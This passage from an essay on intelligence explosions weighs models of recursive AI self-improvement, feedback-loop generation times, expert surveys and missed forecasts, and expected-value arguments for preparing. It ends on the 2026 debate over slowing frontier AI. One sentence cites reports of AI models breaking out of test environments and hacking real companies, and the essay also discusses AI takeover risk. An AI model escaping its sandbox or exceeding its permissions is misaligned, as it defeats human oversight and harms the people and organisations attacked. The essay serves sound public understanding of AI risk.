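The efficiency return of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that growth of 0.85 a year instead of 0.92 would change the main result from an explosion to a fade-out. An explosion at 1.07 would also be slow, with each doubling taking only about 4 percent less time than the one before.

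Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. It uses computing power only to run artificial researchers, not experiments, so it omits the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu studied. It could also understate self-improvement, because people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, and an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue counts only as a more efficient one.

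The assumption about slow human tasks makes a large difference. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, calculates that automating just 13 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The figure is so low because the calculation assumes that the tasks left to people can't hold back the others. The article says such bottlenecks matter in reality and, much like Tadepalli, concludes that AI can overcome them if it takes on new tasks fast enough.

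### How long one round takes

The series adds up to 3.4 years only if each doubling can be as short as the formula requires. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes about 12 hours. A company that needs three months to train a new model can't keep to that schedule.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centres on how real feedback loops work in steps, whereas equations like Solomonoff's treat improvement as a smooth flow. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl grows in small jumps. In AI the jumps are much further apart. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites the instructions around itself, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

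If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, and a vertical asymptote is impossible however large the gains per round. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Some loops are extremely short, but an AI that only rewrites its own instructions, while the underlying model stays the same, would probably soon run out of useful changes.

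This is less reassuring than it may sound. In the earlier series for *r* = 2, suppose that each round brings one doubling and no round can take less than three months. The first five doublings take as long as before, because the fifth takes exactly three months, and every later one also takes three months. A thousandfold gain then takes 4.1 years instead of 3.3.

Ord expects progress in an intelligence explosion to speed up while machines shorten the self-improvement loop, settle into a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and later level off. It might level off well short of the limits of intelligence, for example because even the best possible neural network is far from the best possible mind, or because some skills aren't in any data that an AI could train on. He adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous enough, since it would pack a decade of progress into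 every year without changing the shape of the curve.

Differences in generation time also make the routes to superhuman minds unequal. The figures in this table are rough inferences from how each technology works, not published measurements. The last column gives the improvement each round would need to bring for minds to become ten times better at improving minds within 50 years.

| Route | One round consists of | Time per round | Rounds in 50 years | Gain needed per round |
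|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation, once one exists | Editing a copy and testing it | 1 month | 600 | 0.4% |
| AI software | Training and testing a new model | 3 months | 200 | 1.2% |
| Brain implants | Design, surgery and medical trials | 8 years | 6 | 47% |
| Networks of people | Spreading a new tool and learning to use it | 10 years | 5 | 58% |
| Enhanced children | Growing up and becoming researchers | 25 years | 2 | 216% |

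Breeding embryos in a laboratory might produce a new generation every six months, but that doesn't solve the problem in the last row, because the people it produces can't help with research on the next improvement until they have grown up. For genetic enhancement to run away, each generation would need to be more than three times better than the last at improving its successors, and even then two cycles would take half a century.

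Emulation has the shortest round in the table, but the loop can't start until somebody builds a working emulation. A fast loop could therefore plausibly begin soon only through AI software.

### The state of the loop in late 2026

AI already helps build AI, so a weak version of the self-improvement loop exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's research. It says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, and adds that this outcome isn't inevitable.

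The public record doesn't show self-improvement speeding up AI progress. Epoch's index of AI capabilities kept rising at the same pace while AI's share of the research grew fast. The latest figure from Anthropic's automation index is consistent with research becoming at most 1.35 times as fast. If that had happened at every leading company and progress had kept pace, Epoch's index would now be rising by about 19 points a year instead of 14. The effect may not have appeared yet, because models released in September were mostly the product of earlier work.

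The steady trend also doesn't show that the loop will fade. As long as companies add researchers and chips at a constant rate, progress looks steady whatever *r* is. If research effort doubles every ten months, performance doubles every 14 months with an *r* of 0.7 and every five months with an *r* of 2. Both are exponential growth. The value of *r* determines whether growth speeds up or fades only once performance starts to determine the size of the workforce, and that has barely begun.

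Anthropic's index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return. Between March and August 2026, the share of research that AI did not lead fell from 99 to 74 percent. At that pace, it would halve about once a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply that the share only people can do halves every three or four months, including gains from extra computing power. Putting the slower pace into his formula would cut the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.95, just below the threshold.

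This comparison is crude because it covers only five months of one company's ratings of itself, and staff may be slow to hand over tasks that AI could already do. But it suggests that capability may be less safely above the line than the main estimate implies.

Economists have only recently begun to study the question in detail. Nine of them wrote a paper that works through a series of simple models in which AI speeds up AI research. Two of the nine say in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they want to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, are about to grow even faster. According to Tadepalli, they directly measure how strongly progress responds to its inputs, which requires fewer assumptions than his own approach but makes less use of historical data.

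### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing number is how quickly the best models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli's main source is a study of prices for a small set of freely available models on one test of science questions, over about a year and a half. AI companies could provide much better evidence by reporting how much computing power their newest models need to match last year's models on real research tasks. Research staff is doubling about every ten months, so if efficiency at the leading companies doubles more slowly than that, the loop would fade. If efficiency doubles every five months, *r* is about 2, and a runaway looks likely unless something else prevents it.

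An experiment could test whether scarce computing power limits progress even when AI labour is plentiful. A company could randomly assign some teams ten times as much AI labour and others ten times as much computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. If the extra labour alone achieved almost nothing, the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would be closer to the truth. They plan randomized trials of this general kind. Companies could also check how often an improvement that works on a small model still works on one a thousand times larger.

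Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. A fall from a year to a month, with no loss in the gain per generation, would be a clear warning. He also points out that no measurement over a limited period can prove that a process will run away, because returns that are high today may drop later. METR's time horizon is a poor guide to whether it will, since it could go to infinity just because an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in the tests.

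The most direct evidence would come from a company that let AI do nearly all of its research and then went two years without adding much computing power. If its models improved faster in the second year than in the first, the returns would be above 1, at least for now. If they improved more slowly, Thorstad would have been right about AI research in practice, even when machines do it.

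## Whether concern is justified while experts disagree

Nobody has yet made the measurements that would show whether self-improvement would keep accelerating. So anyone deciding how worried to be has to rely partly on expert opinion, which is divided, and partly on the argument that even a small chance of a singularity is worth preparing for.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. About 300 of them, chosen at random, read a version of Good's argument. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could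 make progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at "about even", meaning 41 to 60 percent. The median was the same in 2016 and 2022.

Individual answers varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey, 29 percent of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely, 21 percent gave it about even odds, and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

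Respondents also imagined that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. The longer period is closer to Chalmers's claim, since he uses "soon after" to mean decades. So the typical AI researcher thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI eventually, but that a sudden jump was unlikely.

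Their dates are less reliable. In 2023 they gave even odds of machines that could do every task by 2047. AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but it dates from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had moved up to 2042. But when the question in the same survey was about every *occupation* instead of every task, the answer was 2098. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap probably comes largely from the wording. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less at conferences.

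Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often about computing power.

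Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. One academic said that a person who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased. Believers tend to join the companies, which need investors, and academics get credit for criticism. The sample also can't show how common either view is, since ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

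The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's April and May 2026 round. Under its demanding definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

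These AGI questions only cover AI up to roughly human level, but another question in the same round is more relevant to a singularity. Panelists forecast how much AI would change society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. A singularity would presumably count as level 10, though AI might conceivably reach that level without one.

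These surveys and interviews cover only AI, so a researcher who expected AI to stall and genetic enhancement to succeed could not say so. This omission hardly affects forecasts for the next twenty years, because children conceived now will not have begun research careers by then. But forecasts to 2100 may understate the total chance of a singularity.

### Dates that came too soon, and too late

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting AGI itself. But people have been predicting dates for related events for sixty years, and some of those dates have passed.

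| Who, and when | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Too early |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Too early |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Too early |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
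| Piet Hut, 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more before a computer beats humans at Go | Too late: it took 19 |
| Paid forecasters, 2021 | AI to score 13% on a set of competition maths problems by mid-2022 | Too late: it scored 50% |

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he was right that it would not arrive before 2005. Kurzweil has sometimes given 2030 as the latest date in his own forecasts.

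The respondents to the 2023 survey were probably cautious forecasters too. They gave AI even odds of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Not all of those questions are as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed. The institute's panel was also cautious about METR's time horizon, the length of the longest task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

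The forecasts that set dates too early were about general intelligence or a singularity, while those that set dates too late were about particular tasks with clear scores. Progress on tests has often beaten expectations without bringing general intelligence as soon as the optimists hoped. Sceptics who cite only the early dates from Good and Yudkowsky, and enthusiasts who cite only the late dates for Go and mathematics, each leave out the other kind of error.

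The missed dates should lower confidence in a singularity, but not by much. Suppose that in 1965 a woman gave an 80 percent chance to a singularity by 2100, spread evenly over the 135 years, and a 20 percent chance to none by then. After 61 years without one, about 44 of her 80 percentage points remain for the years up to 2100. Her new probability of a singularity by 2100 is 44/(44 + 20), or about 69 percent. The missed dates count much more against a forecast that it would happen by 2000.

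### Why a small chance might be enough

Chalmers argued that people should think about how to influence a singularity even if the chance of one is small. The earlier example of the doubtful woman and her billion dollars took the benefit of preparation as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it from several uncertain numbers.

Suppose that

- the chance of a singularity this century is 5 percent,
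- the chance that it would kill everyone, if it came, is 10 percent, and
- $10 billion of preparation would reduce that second chance by one-hundredth of its size, from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 400,000,

at a cost of $25,000 each. American regulators commonly approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved, so by their standard this would be a bargain. But GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. By that standard the preparation is too expensive, unless it cuts the danger by at least five times as much. So whether the money is well spent depends on what else people would do with it.

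The effect of preparation is the least certain of these numbers, and preparation could make things worse. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If there is a 60 percent chance that the money reduces the danger by one-hundredth and a 40 percent chance that it increases it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls by four-fifths and each life saved costs $125,000. The spending is still worthwhile by the regulators' standard, but the risk of doing harm gives donors a reason to prefer work that is unlikely to backfire.

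### Made-up numbers

The obvious objection to this calculation is that its probabilities are made up. In September 2026, many news reports repeated that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton, who said 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10 percent, but Portfolio stresses that the question set no deadline and covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. Because the two figures answer different questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

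When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, some thought it was low and others thought too little was known to estimate it. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Grace and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. If the 5 percent in the example were a million times smaller, the 400,000 expected lives would fall to less than one.

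A person who distrusts every estimate still has to decide what to do. Spending nothing makes sense only if the true probability is low enough, and refusing to estimate it doesn't make it low. It is also much easier to judge whether the probability is high enough for preparation to be worth the money than to say exactly what it is. In the example, if a saved life is worth $10 million, the $10 billion is worth spending as long as the chance of a singularity is at least 1 in 8,000. Few AI researchers seem to put it lower than that. Made-up numbers are therefore a serious problem when choosing between preparation and malaria nets, but a smaller one when deciding whether to prepare at all.

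Expected-value arguments have a different problem when the stakes are enormous. In 2007 Yudkowsky described "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the stranger can name a number of deaths large enough that paying has the higher expected value. A rule that recommends paying anyone who makes a large enough threat is flawed.

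People who worry about AI usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. This is true of a singularity, but the chance that one particular programme prevents a disaster is much smaller. In the example it is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. People still take precautions against risks of roughly that size. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is about 1 in 8,000, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison fails if someone counts everybody who might ever live. If that came to a trillion trillion people, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them would save a trillion lives on average, and it would take priority over every hospital in the world. The example avoids this by counting only people alive now.

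### Present harms and the burden of proof

Some sceptics say that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI is already doing. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) adds that they suspect such talk could lead to rules that favour the biggest companies over smaller competitors. It quotes Yann LeCun, who thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter the information people get. Many researchers worry more about familiar problems. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

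Money and political attention are limited, so the sceptics have a point, and the malaria comparison shows how large the sacrifice could be. But the two kinds of work overlap more than the complaint suggests. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, which is close to LeCun's fear. A law requiring companies to disclose what their most capable systems can do would help with both kinds of work. The objection would be stronger if funding for work on fraud or discrimination fell as funding for work on superintelligence rose. Someone could check this from the budgets.

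Thorstad objects that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence, which he thinks it lacks. This is a good reason not to believe in a singularity, but preparing for one requires much less evidence. To defeat the case for preparation in the example, he would have to show that the probability is below 1 in 8,000, and uncertain estimates of returns to research can hardly justify that much confidence. He would do better to question how much preparation is assumed to help, since even its supporters are mostly guessing.

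### Would enhanced people be safer than machines?

Most warnings about a singularity are about AI and apply only partly to other routes. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow neural networks through training and can't read the networks' plans. According to International Business Times, they also claim that the goals a developer trains into a system will no longer be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. By contrast, an enhanced child would have a human brain and human feelings, and would grow up among people who had known her all her life. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the development of superhuman AI, and they favour making people smarter so that they can tackle the problem better.

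Vinge wrote in 1993 that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human.

Each side has identified a real danger. A dictator with an IQ of 200 would be frightening, and the first parents to use an expensive enhancement would mostly be rich. But enhanced people can't copy themselves and would take decades to grow up, so everyone else would have time to notice and respond, and subsidies could widen access. Vinge's hope depends on designers being able to give a machine kind motives. In 2026 they had trouble even keeping AI systems within their instructions. TVW mentions reports of models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. On present evidence, slow enhancement looks safer than rapidly self-improving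 AI.

Enhancing humans to superintelligence wouldn't be safe in every way, because a company can switch off a misbehaving program or restore an earlier version, but nobody may do either to a person. Brain emulations would combine the disadvantages of humans and software, because they would have human ambitions and could also run fast and in many copies.

The larger difficulty with enhancing people first is that governments would have to hold back AI worldwide for decades while the enhanced children grew up. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to make AI safer directly, even if they agree that enhancing people would be the better route.

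### Preparing without knowing the route

Some preparations would be useful whoever or whatever became superhuman. Factories that can make a new vaccine quickly would help against an engineered virus, whether an AI or an enhanced biologist designed it. Hospitals and power companies that repair their software promptly would be harder to attack. Laws that stop one company or official from gaining unchecked power would help against both Vinge's elite and the owner of a superintelligent machine. Many of these measures would be worth having even if no singularity came.

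Some measures apply only to AI, such as methods for reading what a neural network has learned, or a register of large computing centres. Genetic enhancement would need others, such as long-term studies of the children and public funding for families who couldn't afford it. Brain emulation would raise the question of whether deleting a copy of a person is murder.

A measure that works only for AI is useless if the singularity comes by another route, but this matters little when AI is by far the most likely route. If there is an 80 percent chance that any singularity would come through AI, an AI-only measure needs to be just 25 percent more effective than a general one to be equally valuable, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Measures for genetic enhancement can mostly wait, since the technology would give decades of warning.

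### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories wanted a way to slow progress in case it was needed later, but they didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses.

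According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed with him. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that Amodei wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models.

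Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far stopping is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. He is partly right, since a company with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead. But it would lose revenue, and a company in second place would have no lead to give up.

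Others rejected any slowdown. President Trump emphasized winning the race with China and, according to TVW, chose a voluntary scheme in which companies let intelligence agencies examine new models before release. LeCun thought the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover was overblown, so on his view there was little reason to slow down.

AI researchers have remained divided over how fast AI should progress. In the December 2024 survey, 34 percent said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34 percent if it progressed more slowly and 29 percent if it kept its current pace. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems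 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. These surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show whether opinion has shifted.

A slowdown could also lead to deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8 billion. Counting only lives, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10 percent, a delay that removed a hundredth of the risk would be enough.

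The probability of a singularity cancels out of this comparison because both the cures a delay would postpone and the disasters it might avert depend on a singularity happening. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the extra year. If researchers used it to learn how to control their systems, removing a hundredth of the danger seems a modest goal. But the delay could increase the danger if only the careful companies slowed down and a reckless one took the lead.
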